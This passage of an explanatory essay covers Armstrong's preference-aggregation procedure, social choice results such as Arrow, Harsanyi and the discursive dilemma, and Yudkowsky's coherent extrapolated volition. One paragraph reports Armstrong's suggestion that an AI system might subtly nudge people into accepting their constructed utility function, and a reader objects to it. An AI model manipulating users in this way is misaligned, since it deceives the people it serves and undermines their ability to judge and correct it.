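The next step is to extend each partial preference to situations the person has never considered, so that a fear of being mugged might become a general aversion to violence. The procedure then puts the extended preferences on a common scale and adds them up:

U(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x).

Here x is a possible outcome, which may include its history and the person's own state of mind. Each u scores x by one of the extended preferences, and each w is a weight. Armstrong expects the sum to produce compromises, because few preferences are exact opposites. For example, someone with both charitable and murderous urges could combine charity work with violent video games.

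He uses a different default method for preferences about what kind of person to be, because he thinks they are more fragile. He combines them with a smooth version of the minimum, so a high score on one can't easily make up for a very low score on another. Suppose Ana wants to be both disciplined and easy-going. A strict diet scores 9 for discipline and 1 for being easy-going, while eating cake only on Saturdays scores 5 and 4. Adding the scores favours the strict diet by 10 to 9, but comparing the lowest scores favours cake on Saturdays by 4 to 1.

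In Armstrong's method, preferences about preferences raise or lower the weights of other preferences, so a vague wish to be consistent needn't override a strong love for a particular person. Armstrong arranges these preferences in levels, and each level can affect only the levels below it. Otherwise a wish for simple values could increase its own weight, since it is a simple value too.

The result is one utility function for one person at one time. Armstrong says the procedure constructs this function rather than discovers it. He wants it to be adequate rather than elegant, and this is his main disagreement with philosophers who recommend *reflective equilibrium*, in which a person revises her preferences until they all fit together. He points out that a person can easily reach such an equilibrium by having very simple preferences or none, and he thinks losing something people care about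 is a bigger risk than a messy result.

He once tried a rough version of the procedure on himself by ranking ten Star Wars films. He was sure about the best and the worst, but made up most of the order by comparing films on whatever criteria came to mind and then removing circular preferences. He thought the order would have been substantially different on another day or in another mood. He also noticed that he had favoured rankings he could defend in public, and he wasn't sure whether that was a preference about his preferences or just another preference. If he couldn't tell in his own case, a system would have trouble sorting other people's attitudes into the levels the procedure requires.

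### Adding up Ana

Suppose a system finds two partial preferences in Ana, one for cake and one for feeling well the next day, and weights each by its strength at that moment. With the earlier values and discounting, cake has a weight of 5 in the morning and feeling well has a weight of about 5.3. In the evening the weights are 10 and 8. The procedure therefore gives Ana different utility functions in the morning and evening, with opposite rankings of eating the cake and skipping it.

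Her wish not to crave cake might remove the conflict. If it lowers the weight of the craving by more than a fifth, the evening weight of cake falls below 8 and both utility functions rank going without higher. If it lowers the weight by only a tenth, cake still ranks higher in the evening, by 9 to 8. Armstrong admits that the choice of how much influence to give such wishes is somewhat arbitrary.

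He also considers averaging over a longer period. Suppose the system takes five readings, four when Ana feels as she does in the morning and one in the evening. Adding the weights gives cake 4 × 5 + 10 = 30 and feeling well about 29.3, so cake wins. But to keep strong feelings in the evening from dominating, the system might first rescale each reading so that its two weights add up to 1. Cake then has a weight of 0.484 in each of the four readings and 0.556 in the other. Its total is about 2.49 out of 5, so going without wins.

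Armstrong knows his procedure involves many such choices, and hopes that every reasonable way of making them avoids disaster. This is plausible for Ana, because she will be fine with or without the cake. That hope is less reassuring for the woman who refuses anaesthesia before labour and begs for it during it. If two reasonable ways of adding up her attitudes give opposite answers, she may think one of them is inadequate.

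Ana might also reject the result simply because a machine produced it. Armstrong thinks nearly everyone would react this way. He suggests involving people in constructing their own utility functions, and says that if the result is safe, it might even be good for the AI system to nudge them subtly towards accepting it. A reader objected that anyone who discovered the manipulation would trust the system less. Nudging them would also undermine the rest of the plan, which has elaborate safeguards to prevent the questioner from changing the preferences it is trying to learn.

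### What the procedure would need to know

Wei Dai, who writes about the philosophical problems of AI alignment, objects to the step that extends partial preferences to new situations. He values the existence of positive conscious experiences, but can't tell whether an arbitrary physical system contains a mind that is having one. Extending his preference to every possible universe would require a way to tell. Armstrong had written that standard machine learning should be able to extend partial preferences. Dai argues that people extend them by doing philosophy, so an AI system would have to learn to do philosophy too.

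Armstrong conceded that machine learning isn't ready for this. He places the difficulty in an earlier step, where the system works out what a person's concepts refer to, but that doesn't make the problem any easier. In the interview, he says that gaps in people's values are harder to deal with than contradictions or changes. For example, if a newly elected leader starts to act like a dictator, people may not know whether to resist him as a tyrant or put up with him until the next election, and they may have no preference that covers the case.

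In response, Armstrong proposes avoiding futures in which familiar moral categories stop working. That would make Dai's objection less urgent, and the objection hardly affects whether Ana should have cake tonight. But a powerful AI system may have to deal with unfamiliar cases, such as whether switching off a program kills someone. Dai also worries about people who are confident and wrong about how to settle such questions. If there are moral facts, a procedure that follows people's own views about their values could make their mistakes permanent. Armstrong doubts that there are such facts and would give less weight to bad preferences about preferences, but somebody would have to judge which ones are bad.

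Another reader doubted that the output should be a utility function. Suppose Ana wants an assistant that accepts correction. The most direct way to represent this is a test that scores decision processes. To turn that test into a utility function, a designer has to work out which decision process each state of the world would indicate, then convert that process's score into utility. Each conversion could introduce errors that a capable assistant might exploit.

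Armstrong prefers a utility function for two reasons. It is easier to apply in new situations, and it is more stable, because an agent without one can lose value through its own choices and will be under pressure to become consistent. Ana's job swaps show how such losses can happen, but she could avoid them without ranking the two careers. A set of utility functions would represent her more faithfully but would sometimes leave her assistant without an answer.

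### Learning about values or changing them

Armstrong treats the missing parts of Ana's ranking as something to construct. But people often talk as if they discover their preferences, saying things like "I thought I wanted to be a lawyer, but I was wrong." In 2024, Wentworth and Lorell took such remarks as evidence that the brain forms beliefs about its own values. They suggested that the brain bases these beliefs on *reward*, its signals of pleasure, disgust and the like.

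In their example, a man tries escamoles, enjoys them, and concludes that they are good. When he learns that they are ant larvae, he feels disgusted and lowers his opinion. He raises it again when he hears that they are healthy, without any new sensation, because he already values health. Finally, he reflects that he has a built-in aversion to putting insects in his mouth, decides that his disgust is weak evidence of what he really values, and raises his opinion a little more.

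The last step is an ordinary inference called *explaining away*. A wet pavement raises the probability that it rained, but that probability falls once we learn that a sprinkler was on. Suppose the man starts with a 30 per cent probability that he truly objects to eating insects and, independently, a 50 per cent probability that he has the built-in aversion. Either one would certainly cause disgust. When he feels disgusted, the probability of a true objection rises to 0.3/0.65, or about 46 per cent. When he learns that he has the aversion, it drops back to 30 per cent.

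Steven Byrnes agreed that people's desires shift as they learn and think, but he objected to calling this learning about values. Learning about something brings a person's beliefs closer to a fact about it, and Byrnes doesn't think desires converge in this way. Another critic added that someone who tries a thing and is disappointed has learned about the thing, not about his values. In this critic's view, a teenager who grows out of an ideal has changed without learning about his values.

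Wentworth replied that he and Lorell were claiming only that the brain reasons *as if* it had values to discover. He compared the brain to a program that is certain it is observing the Game of Life, a simulation of patterns on a grid, when it is connected to a webcam. The program would keep trying to locate patterns that didn't exist. This brings him much closer to Byrnes, since both can accept that nothing in Ana settles what she truly values.

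He still thinks talk of values can be useful, just like talk of an apple in a computer-generated video. No real apple exists, but a viewer can predict what it will look like next, and if half the screen turns blue, she will sensibly blame the television. A reader objected that without a real apple, nobody could be wrong to say that the apple had turned half blue. People disagree in the same way about a machine that would give them a wonderful simulated life, with some counting the pleasure it offers as a sign of what they value and others counting it as interference.

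Wentworth answered that some uncertainty is normal even for useful concepts. In a simple statistical model of a gas, temperature remains slightly uncertain even to someone who knows every particle's speed. But for a gas of 10²² particles, the uncertainty is about one part in a hundred billion, and observers with different starting assumptions almost exactly agree. Two people who disagree about the machine, however, can know all the same facts and still give opposite answers.

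An experiment could test whether wants behave like beliefs about a fixed fact. Suppose a woman expects a new food to be worth 5, then has one tasting worth 10 and one worth 0. If she treats the tastings as equally good evidence about a fixed value, she can average all three numbers and get 5, whichever tasting came first. If each tasting instead moves her desire halfway towards the latest reward, she ends at 3.75 when the bad tasting comes last and at 6.25 when the good one does. Researchers could give two groups the same tastings in opposite orders. Both groups would also learn an ordinary fact, such as how often a machine pays out, because people can give too much weight to recent evidence about facts too. The results would support Byrnes's view if the order affected people's wants much more than their beliefs about the machine, and if the difference lasted.

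The experiments in which a neutral sound made people prefer certain snacks suggest another test. Researchers could tell the participants what the sound had done and offer them the snacks again. If the brain treats liking as evidence, this explanation should weaken the preference at once, without any more tasting. But people might also like the snack less because they resent being tricked. To check for that, the researchers could train a second group to like a snack *less* and then tell them about it. If the explanation weakens the effect of the training, this group should like the snack more, whereas resentment should make them like it even less.

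## Whether humanity has a preference of its own

Ana's assistant has to deal with one person's conflicting attitudes, but a system meant to serve everyone would have to deal with the attitudes of billions of people. Its designers might say that it should do "what humanity wants". That could mean the things that everyone wants. It could mean the result of a rule that combines everyone's preferences into a single ranking, much as an election turns votes into a winner. Or it could mean the preference of humanity itself, if humanity is an agent made up of people, as a court or a company arguably is.

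### What everyone shares

If every living person would prefer to avoid a pandemic, then humanity prefers to avoid one in a sense that hardly anyone would dispute. Researchers could in principle discover this by finding out what each person prefers. That would be hard, but it wouldn't require a rule for settling disagreements.

But few preferences are unanimous. If even one person hopes for a pandemic, the preference against one isn't unanimous, and almost any policy that helps millions of people makes somebody worse off. A ranking that included only comparisons everybody accepts would have gaps, like the one between Ana's two careers, on nearly every question people argue about.

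People can also share values without ranking options in the same way. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) describes a society's values in two parts. Its members agree on what each value means in practice, so they might all recognise which of two train journeys is cheaper and which is more comfortable. But they weigh these values differently, so the researchers group people who weigh them similarly. The number of groups can range from one to the number of people, and adding groups represents each person better but makes the description more complex. A system that had to choose one policy for everybody would still need a way to combine the groups' rankings.

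### Majorities that go round in circles

Suppose humanity consists of Ana, Ben and Chloe, who can afford a vaccine, a power station or a telescope.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Vaccine | Power station | Telescope |
| Ben | Power station | Telescope | Vaccine |
| Chloe | Telescope | Vaccine | Power station |

Majority votes between pairs of options form a cycle here, as the hiring committee's did. The vaccine beats the power station, which beats the telescope, which beats the vaccine. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. They give a lot of power to whoever chooses the order of the votes. If the first vote is between the vaccine and the power station, the vaccine wins and then loses to the telescope. If the first vote is between the power station and the telescope, the power station wins and then loses to the vaccine.

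Requiring a larger majority doesn't always prevent a group's preferences from being circular. Suppose 100 people rank 100 options by following the same list, but each starts at a different place and returns to the top after reaching the end. For each option except the last, 99 of them prefer it to the next one, and 99 prefer the last option to the first.

The economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any rule for combining rankings could do better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out five conditions:

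1. *Unrestricted domain*: the rule works whatever rankings people have.
2. *Social ordering*: the result is always a complete and transitive ranking, perhaps with ties.
3. *Weak Pareto*: if everyone prefers A to B, the result ranks A above B.
4. *Non-dictatorship*: there is nobody whose preferences the result always follows, whatever other people prefer.
5. *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: how the result ranks A against B depends only on how people rank A against B.

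Arrow proved that if there are more than two options, no rule meets all five conditions.

A rule that doesn't have to work for every combination of rankings can meet the other conditions, but only if people's preferences are suitably alike. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that an odd number of voters never produce a majority cycle if the options lie on a line and each voter likes them less the further they are from her favourite in either direction. If Ana wants to spend €10 on a party, Ben €20 and Chloe €30, majority voting selects €20, the favourite of the voter in the middle. The vaccine, the power station and the telescope don't fit on such a line, because the middle option would be nobody's last choice, and each of the three is somebody's last choice. Discussion sometimes brings people's preferences closer to Black's pattern, but eight billion people can't easily discuss everything.

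Giving up the demand for a ranking means accepting cycles, so the outcome can depend on the order in which options are voted on. A smaller concession is to require preference, but not indifference, to be transitive. Allan Gibbard showed that every rule of this kind that meets Arrow's other conditions has a group of oligarchs. What they all prefer becomes the social preference, and any one of them can veto a social preference that goes against their own.

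Without the Pareto condition, the rule could rank B above A when everyone prefers A. Arrow thought that hardly anyone could defend this, but Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that the condition can conflict with letting people decide private matters for themselves. Without the ban on dictators, the rule could copy Ana's ranking and ignore Ben and Chloe.

The independence condition is the most controversial of the five, and many familiar voting methods violate it. In the *Borda count*, an option earns points for its place on each voter's list. Suppose one voter ranks four options A, B, C, D and two others rank them B, A, C, D. With 4 points for first place and 1 for last, B beats A by 11 to 10. If the first voter moves B to the bottom of her list, B drops to 9 points and A wins, although every voter still ranks A and B in the same order. She can therefore help A win by misreporting where she ranks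 B, an objection Borda is said to have answered by saying that his method was meant for honest people.

Voters could also grade each option as good, acceptable or bad, and the group could rank the options by their middle grades. With an odd number of voters, this method meets all five conditions once they are restated for grades. But it depends on people meaning roughly the same thing by "good". If Ben calls most things good and Chloe hardly ever does, their grades may be no more useful than their rankings.

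The political scientist William Riker took Arrow's theorem to show that government by the will of the people is incoherent. His conclusion is too strong, because people's actual preferences may not produce a cycle, and a rule that breaks one of Arrow's conditions can still be good enough to use. But good rules can disagree. After the first voter's change, two of the three voters still prefer B to A, so majority voting selects B while the Borda count selects A. Nothing in the three rankings shows whether the group "really" wants A or B.

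### Adding up utilities

Rankings leave out how strongly people feel. If Ana strongly prefers the vaccine to the telescope and Ben only slightly prefers the telescope, a rule should perhaps take that into account. But Sen found that putting numbers on each person's strength of preference doesn't avoid Arrow's result unless different people's numbers are comparable.

The economist John Harsanyi reached a more positive result in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). Suppose that everyone's preferences between gambles obey expected utility theory, and that the social ranking of gambles does too. Suppose also that whenever everyone is indifferent between two gambles, so is the social ranking. Then, as Mongin (1994) states the theorem, social utility has the form

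u = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b.

Each numbered u is one person's utility, each a is a weight, and b is a constant. If the social ranking must also place one gamble above another whenever it is better for someone and worse for nobody, all the weights are positive.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain the proof with an example in which two people share fruit. Suppose Ben and Chloe both like bananas most and coconuts least, so for each of them a banana has a utility of 1 and a coconut 0. For Ben, an apple has a utility of 0.6, which means that he is indifferent between an apple and a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of a banana and a 40 per cent chance of a coconut. For Chloe, a strawberry has a utility of 0.5. On the social scale, the outcome scores 1 if both get bananas and 0 if both get coconuts. What is the score if Ben gets an apple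 and Chloe gets a strawberry?

In one coin toss, heads gives Ben an apple and Chloe a strawberry, and tails gives them both coconuts. In another, heads gives Ben an apple and Chloe a coconut, and tails gives Ben a coconut and Chloe a strawberry. Each of them has an even chance of getting the better fruit in either toss, so both are indifferent between the tosses, and the social ranking must place them equal. The score for the apple and the strawberry together must therefore equal the score for Ben's apple alone plus the score for Chloe's strawberry alone. If a banana for Ben alone scores w and a banana for Chloe alone scores v, the total is 0.6w + 0.5v.

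The proof doesn't determine w and v separately, although they have to add up to 1. Equal weights give a score of 0.55, and weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.59. The weights matter more when people want different things:

| | Option x | Option y |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Person 2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Sum | 1 | 0.8 |
| Person 2, with the scale doubled | 0 | 1.6 |
| New sum | 1 | 1.6 |

Doubling person 2's scale makes y win but changes none of her preferences. If she was indifferent between some third option worth 0.4 and an even chance of x or y, she still is, because both are now worth 0.8. A designer could also make y win without doubling her scale, by giving person 2 more than 1.25 times the weight of person 1.

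One apparently neutral solution is to make everyone's scale run from 0 for their worst option to 1 for their best. Then x and y tie. But suppose a third option becomes available, worth 1 to person 2 on her original scale and 0 to person 1. It is now at the top of person 2's scale, so y goes back to 0.8 and x beats y. The group's ranking of x and y has changed although nobody's opinion of either has, so this method violates independence, as the Borda count does.

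Philosophers disagree about whether Harsanyi's theorem assumes that people's utilities are comparable. John Broome thought it does, while Richard Jeffrey thought the theorem lets us work out the comparisons from a social ranking we judge to be fair. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk side with Harsanyi and Jacob Nebel, who reject both views. The theorem's weights convert each person's utility into points on the social scale, much as prices convert litres of milk and metres of cloth into euros without requiring litres and metres to be comparable. Two people could accept all of Harsanyi's assumptions and still use different weights.

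The assumptions are also open to question. If a hospital has one kidney and two equally needy patients, many people think tossing a coin is better than just picking one of them. A social ranking that obeys expected utility theory can't rank the coin toss higher if it counts only who ends up with the kidney. Sen also objected that utilities inferred from gambles may not measure how well off people are. For example, if utility is the square root of well-being, two people with 5 units of well-being each have a total utility of about 4.47, while one person with 10 and another with 0 have a total of about 3.16, although total well-being is the same.

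The theorem also assumes that a social ranking exists and describes the form it must have, so it can't show that humanity has one.

### A common scale for different people

People often compare how much others would gain from something. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, imagines someone with a spare ticket to a Mozart concert who asks herself which friend would enjoy it most. Adding up people's utilities requires comparing their gains in this way. The philosopher John Rawls's principle of doing the best for the worst-off people can instead require comparing their *levels* of utility, to identify who is worst off.

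The traditional objection to comparing preferences between people is that nobody has direct access to anyone else's mind. *Weighted Utilitarianism* (Argenziano and Gilboa, 2018) quotes the economist Gareth Myles, who writes that stronger assumptions about comparability require "an increasing degree of pure faith".

Harsanyi replied that people's tastes differ because of their genes, education and experience. If A is a person's situation and R is a complete list of such differences, a single function V(A, R) should give anyone's utility. We know little about V, so we often make mistakes when we compare people's utility, but he thought that mistaken comparisons can still be meaningful.

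This works well if V is already on a common scale. But suppose V predicts everyone's choices perfectly. Another function that doubles V's numbers for people with person 2's characteristics, and matches V for everyone else, would predict exactly the same choices. Behaviour alone can't show which function is right, as with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem about a single person.

A brain scan might do better, but scientists would have to decide whether to count spikes per neuron or spikes in total. Suppose certain neurons each fire 10 more spikes per second in person 1 when she expects x instead of y, and 8 more in person 2 when she expects y instead of x. That seems to support the original numbers, 1 and 0.8. But if person 2 has twice as many of these neurons, her total signal rises by more than person 1's. One count might better predict how hard each person works for her favourite option,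 but effort also depends on how tiring she finds the work.

Adaptation causes another problem for comparing neural signals between people. If human neurons adjust to the range of values on offer, as the monkeys' neurons did in the juice experiments, the strongest signal in each person may mean only "the best of these options". Comparing signals would then amount to putting each person's preferences on a scale from 0 to 1. Hayden and Niv's doubts about whether such signals represent value at all apply here too. *Neural reward system reflects individual value comparison strategy in cost-benefit decisions*, a brain-imaging study of 35 volunteers, warns that many earlier studies assumed the brain encodes subjective values without testing other explanations.

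Even with all this settled, the comparison would also require assuming that equal amounts of the signal count as equal amounts of preference in different people. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that the same physical change could affect people's well-being differently depending on the circumstances. The assumption is reasonable for two people with toothache, whose brains are similar, but less so for people whose brains work very differently.

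Another possible unit is the smallest improvement in happiness that a person can notice. The idea comes from the nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth, and Ng defends it in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*. However, if Ben notices every extra €1,000 of income and Chloe notices only every €2,000, this method implies that Ben gains twice as much from a €10,000 raise, even though he may just be more observant.

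A rough scale could still be useful. Suppose the evidence showed that person 2's weight should be between half and twice person 1's. This wouldn't determine whether x or y is better. But if y were worth 100 to person 2 and x only 1 to person 1, y would be better with any weight in that range. Brain measurements might therefore help with clear cases, as long as people agreed on how the measurements relate to the strength of a preference.

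### Courts, companies and humanity

A group may also have a view that isn't a simple sum of its members' views. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) describes three judges who must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, she is liable only if there was a valid contract and she broke it.

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
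| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but a majority accepts each premise and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. This is the *discursive dilemma*. If the court votes on liability, it can't justify its verdict with reasons that a majority accepts. If it votes on the premises and draws the conclusion from them, it finds her liable even though two of its three judges think she isn't.

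Changing the voting rule doesn't solve the problem, because List and Pettit proved that no procedure can accept every combination of consistent opinions, treat all members alike, treat all questions alike and always produce complete and consistent judgments for the group. A similar problem arises with preferences, because a ranking consists of judgments like "the vaccine is better than the power station", and a majority cycle is an inconsistent set of such judgments.

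A group can avoid inconsistency by deciding some questions first and letting those answers settle the others, or by giving someone authority to resolve conflicts. It could also require unanimity, but then it would often have no view. List and Pettit mention a political party that decides in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. When it considers in September whether to cut other spending, it has to take its earlier decisions into account or revise them, whatever its members think by then.

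A group that keeps its judgments consistent in this way behaves much like a single agent, and its view can differ from every member's. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three workers who own a company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. A majority thinks the danger is serious, a majority thinks the device would work, and a majority thinks the loss of pay is bearable. But each worker rejects one of these claims, so all three oppose the plan. If the company votes on each claim separately, it will buy the device. An assistant for the company would have to choose between the company's decision and its owners' unanimous preference. Following the company's decision seems odd, since nobody else's pay is at stake. Following the group's judgment makes more sense for a court, which owes the public a reasoned decision.

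Whether humanity is such an agent depends on how it is organised. List argues in *Collective Wisdom* that a group agent needs a structure for forming collective judgments, such as a voting procedure or a way of issuing joint reports. A random crowd of pedestrians has no such structure.

Humanity as a whole is more like the pedestrians than the court. In the United Nations General Assembly, each state has one vote, whether it has ten thousand inhabitants or more than a billion, and most resolutions aren't binding. Any of the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto its substantive decisions, much like Gibbard's oligarchs. Treaties can let states decide more together on particular subjects. Every UN member state has joined the Montreal Protocol on protecting the ozone layer, and its parties can tighten some limits by a vote that also binds the states that voted against. On ozone,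 the world's states may come close to forming a group agent. But the members of that group are governments, and it takes no position on most of what people care about.

The idea that a people can have its own will is much older than this research. In *The Social Contract* (1762), Jean-Jacques Rousseau distinguished the "general will", which aims at the common good, from the "will of all", the sum of what individuals want for themselves. He thought citizens who unite under a social contract form a single body with one will, and that a citizen who loses a vote was mistaken about the general will.

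Calling the losers mistaken makes sense if the vote is about a fact. Suppose three voters judge independently and each is right 60 per cent of the time. Their majority is then right about 65 per cent of the time, and adding more such voters brings this close to 100 per cent. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) say in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that common methods of training AI on human feedback similarly treat disagreement as noise around a shared truth. But if Ben wants the power station and Chloe wants the telescope, neither has to be wrong. Rousseau could reply that they should be voting on what is best for everyone. In that case the vote is only evidence of the correct answer, and something else has to make that answer correct.

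Rousseau didn't think the general will extended to the whole world. Denis Diderot had written in 1755 of a general will of the human species. In a chapter he left out of the published book, Rousseau objected that humanity isn't the kind of society that could have one.

### Facts to discover and choices to make

Researchers could discover which preferences everyone shares, at least to the extent that they can discover what any one person prefers. They can also discover whether a group has the procedures that make it an agent, and at present humanity mostly lacks them. People could build such procedures, but the resulting preference would depend partly on the design they chose.

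When people disagree and there is no group agent, somebody has to choose a rule, and usually a common scale. Once they have, what the rule selects is a matter of fact. The choice of rule needn't be arbitrary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains that Sen saw the field as a search for conditions that single out a good method. In 1952, Kenneth May showed that with only two options, majority rule is the only method that always gives a result, treats voters alike, treats the options alike and breaks a tie in favour of an option when one voter moves towards it. Few people would object to these conditions, but they are value judgments, as Arrow said of his own. If Ana and Ben agree on them, they have good reason to accept the majority's decision between two options, even though humanity had no preference between those options before the vote.

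## Extrapolating and combining the wishes of everyone

Voting rules and weighted sums combine the preferences people already have. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed first working out what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. He expected that they would then disagree less, leaving fewer conflicts to resolve by voting or weighting.

Suppose 100 people disagree about a weekly holy day. Sixty believe that God commands everyone to rest on it and will punish the whole community if some people work. The other forty want to decide for themselves when to work. An AI system that serves all 100 has to choose between compulsory rest and free choice.

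### The diamond in the other box

In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred has to choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. He guesses that it is in box A and asks for that one, but the diamond is in box B. A friend who knows this and hands him box A has done what Fred asked without helping him. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's *decision* is to take box A, but his *volition* is to have box B.

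Fred would ask for box B if he knew just one more fact. In a harder case, he decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. A system that could examine Fred's mind would find that his real motive is hatred. Fred also thinks hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If he hated Steve less, the plan would horrify him. Yudkowsky concludes that the killing is not part of Fred's volition, although Fred might need years to agree.

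The *coherent extrapolated volition* of humanity is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. The last condition accounts for people changing one another's minds, which a model of each person thinking alone would miss. People's wishes would also determine which of their desires the extrapolation should include.

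Yudkowsky uses three quantities to describe how an extrapolation can go wrong:

- *Spread* is unpredictability. The best available prediction may be that Fred has a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow.
- *Muddle* is self-contradiction. Fred might not want a banana if he got one, and complain if he didn't.
- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now. At a short distance he would readily agree, at a medium distance he would need long education and argument, and at a long distance he would find the result incomprehensible.

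### Acting on agreement

Extrapolated wishes *cohere* when many people strongly want the same thing, with little spread or muddle, and few strongly oppose it. This differs from a majority vote because 10 per cent of humanity with a clear, strong preference might cancel out 60 per cent with a weak, muddled one. Preventing something requires less agreement than bringing it about. Yudkowsky imagines an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake for reasons we can't understand. He thinks this would be a good reason to stop people from destroying cheesecakes, but not to fill everyone's life with them. If the extrapolation becomes too chaotic, the system should stop rather than guess.

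The dispute about the holy day depends largely on whether God punishes communities. If God doesn't, and the sixty would accept this after learning more, they would lose their main reason for compelling the others. If God does, the forty would have a good reason to rest. But if no evidence can settle the question, or if the sixty's faith doesn't depend on evidence, the two groups would still disagree after reflection. In that case the system wouldn't make rest compulsory, because doing so would force a specific outcome on people who strongly oppose it.

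However, a system that leaves the matter alone still favors one side if the law already makes everyone rest, because that law stays in force. The designers may also have taken sides earlier, when they decided what counts as knowing more. If they were sure that God doesn't exist and built that into the extrapolation, believers would see the result as the designers' opinion rather than their own improved wish.

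LessWrong's *Coherent extrapolated volition* quotes Yudkowsky's explanation that "coherent" means the system should act only where extrapolated wishes agree and keep options open elsewhere, not that all the wishes agree. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the proposal, gives the example of people who all want to avoid being killed by an AI but disagree about pizza toppings. The system should protect them and leave the toppings to them.

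The two statements differ about what to do if people's extrapolated wishes don't cohere. In 2004, Yudkowsky would let the designers try a few other plausible definitions of "want". If those failed too, the answer might be that humanity doesn't want anything. According to the Arbital page, a complete lack of agreement is a sign that the designers have chosen a silly definition. That is plausible when the question is whether people want to survive. But if designers discard every definition that yields no common wish, they can't cite the one they keep as evidence that a common wish exists.

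### What Yudkowsky has changed

Yudkowsky said his essay was obsolete before he had finished it. Two days after writing the rules for how much agreement the system needs, he decided they shouldn't be permanent. They might suit a world that people would like to live in, but the extrapolation was meant only as a first step, to find out what people would want to replace it with. If replacing the rules required near-unanimity, the designers' first attempt might last forever.

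He no longer proposes this as a plan for the first very capable AI, though he still considers it an ideal. According to Arbital, that first system should carry out limited tasks, because extrapolating humanity's wishes is too complicated to get right on the first attempt. People could agree in advance to try it later, once they were extremely confident that they could give an AI a complicated goal.

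The later version also has a safeguard against a selfish majority. Suppose 90 per cent of people, even after reflection, would be happy to create artificial minds and enslave them. The system would extrapolate everyone's wishes, then check whether the extrapolated contributors to the project find the result intolerable. If they do, it repeats the extrapolation without the parts of people that would ignore everyone else's wishes if they had the power to. If the contributors reject that result as well, the system shuts down. In 2004, Yudkowsky argued that programmers may switch the system off but not steer it. Under the safeguard, the contributors' objection can also change whose wishes count.

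### Whether knowledge would end disagreement

Yudkowsky traces much disagreement to mistakes about facts, poor reasoning, and impulses that people would rather not have. He adds that when wishes are combined, hatred tends to cancel out while love adds up. Catholics and Protestants who hated each other in Belfast wanted opposite things, but Gandhi and Martin Luther King both wished everyone well, so their wishes reinforced each other. Hatred cancels out only if it is about equal on each side. If 95 people hate the other 5, nearly all the hatred is directed at the 5, so little of it cancels out.

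History gives the premise some support. Most people now condemn slavery, and some of its defenders relied on false claims, such as Samuel Cartwright's claim that enslaved people who ran away were ill. But slaveholders also profited from slavery, and correcting Cartwright would not have removed that motive. Yudkowsky also points out that a visitor from 1800 would be horrified by much of life in 2000, including things we consider progress. He had only an intuition that most people want to become better, and he called it worthless as reasoning.

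Careful thinkers might also reach different conclusions about what they want. What a person wants can depend on the order in which she learns things, as with Ana's medical lecture and recipe book. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has questioned whether people are similar enough to agree once they pursue their values to extremes. For example, Ben and Chloe might both value happiness and knowledge and agree on every question about schools. But when designing a civilisation spanning the galaxy, Ben might want as many happy minds as possible, while Chloe might want a few minds that understand everything.

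In *Convergence and Compromise*, published by Forethought in 2025, the philosophers Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill examined the premise by asking whether most people with power, under reasonably good conditions, would come to understand what makes the future good and be motivated to pursue it. In a summary, Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, they call this improbable if *anti-realism* is true, roughly the view that no moral facts exist independently of people's attitudes. Even people who agree that only pleasure matters still have to decide which experience is best, and different ways of reflecting could lead them to different answers. Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore also consider compromise between people who never converge. Yudkowsky can't easily appeal to moral facts in reply, since he thought it unlikely that there is a single moral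 theory that would convince everyone.

Some defenders of extrapolation accept that it could have many possible results. They argue that if most of these would be good by human standards, picking one at random would be far better than letting an AI pursue a goal that nobody shares. This is a reasonable defence of the plan, but it requires giving up the idea that humanity has one extrapolated preference. It also might not reassure the sixty or the forty if some of the results include compulsory rest and others the end of the religion.

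### Preferences as correct answers

Extrapolation assumes that people can be wrong about what they want. In an online discussion of how to formalise preferences, Vladimir Nesov argued that a preference is the correct answer to a question, which may differ from the answer a person's brain gives. In his view, the questions that matter compare complete plans or histories of the world, which are too large for anyone to understand. A yes-or-no question in English simplifies these comparisons, and people also make mistakes when they answer it.

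A calculator with a faulty key might display 6 for 2 + 3, but arithmetic still determines that the correct answer is 5. It is less clear what would determine the correct answer about Ana's cake. Another participant in the discussion asked Nesov whether he also believed in an ideal market price that actual trading distorts.

The same participant doubted that there is a single canonical way to turn preferences with gaps and circles into a complete, consistent ranking. Arbital has a suitable example, a person who prefers onions to pineapple on pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. Dropping any one of these three preferences breaks the circle:

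| Preference dropped | Resulting ranking |
|---|---|
| Mushrooms over onions | Onions, pineapple, mushrooms |
| Onions over pineapple | Pineapple, mushrooms, onions |
| Pineapple over mushrooms | Mushrooms, onions, pineapple |

Each repair changes only one comparison, but each puts a different topping first. More information about the person might give a reason to choose one repair, for example if she regards one comparison as a mistake, but such information may not exist.

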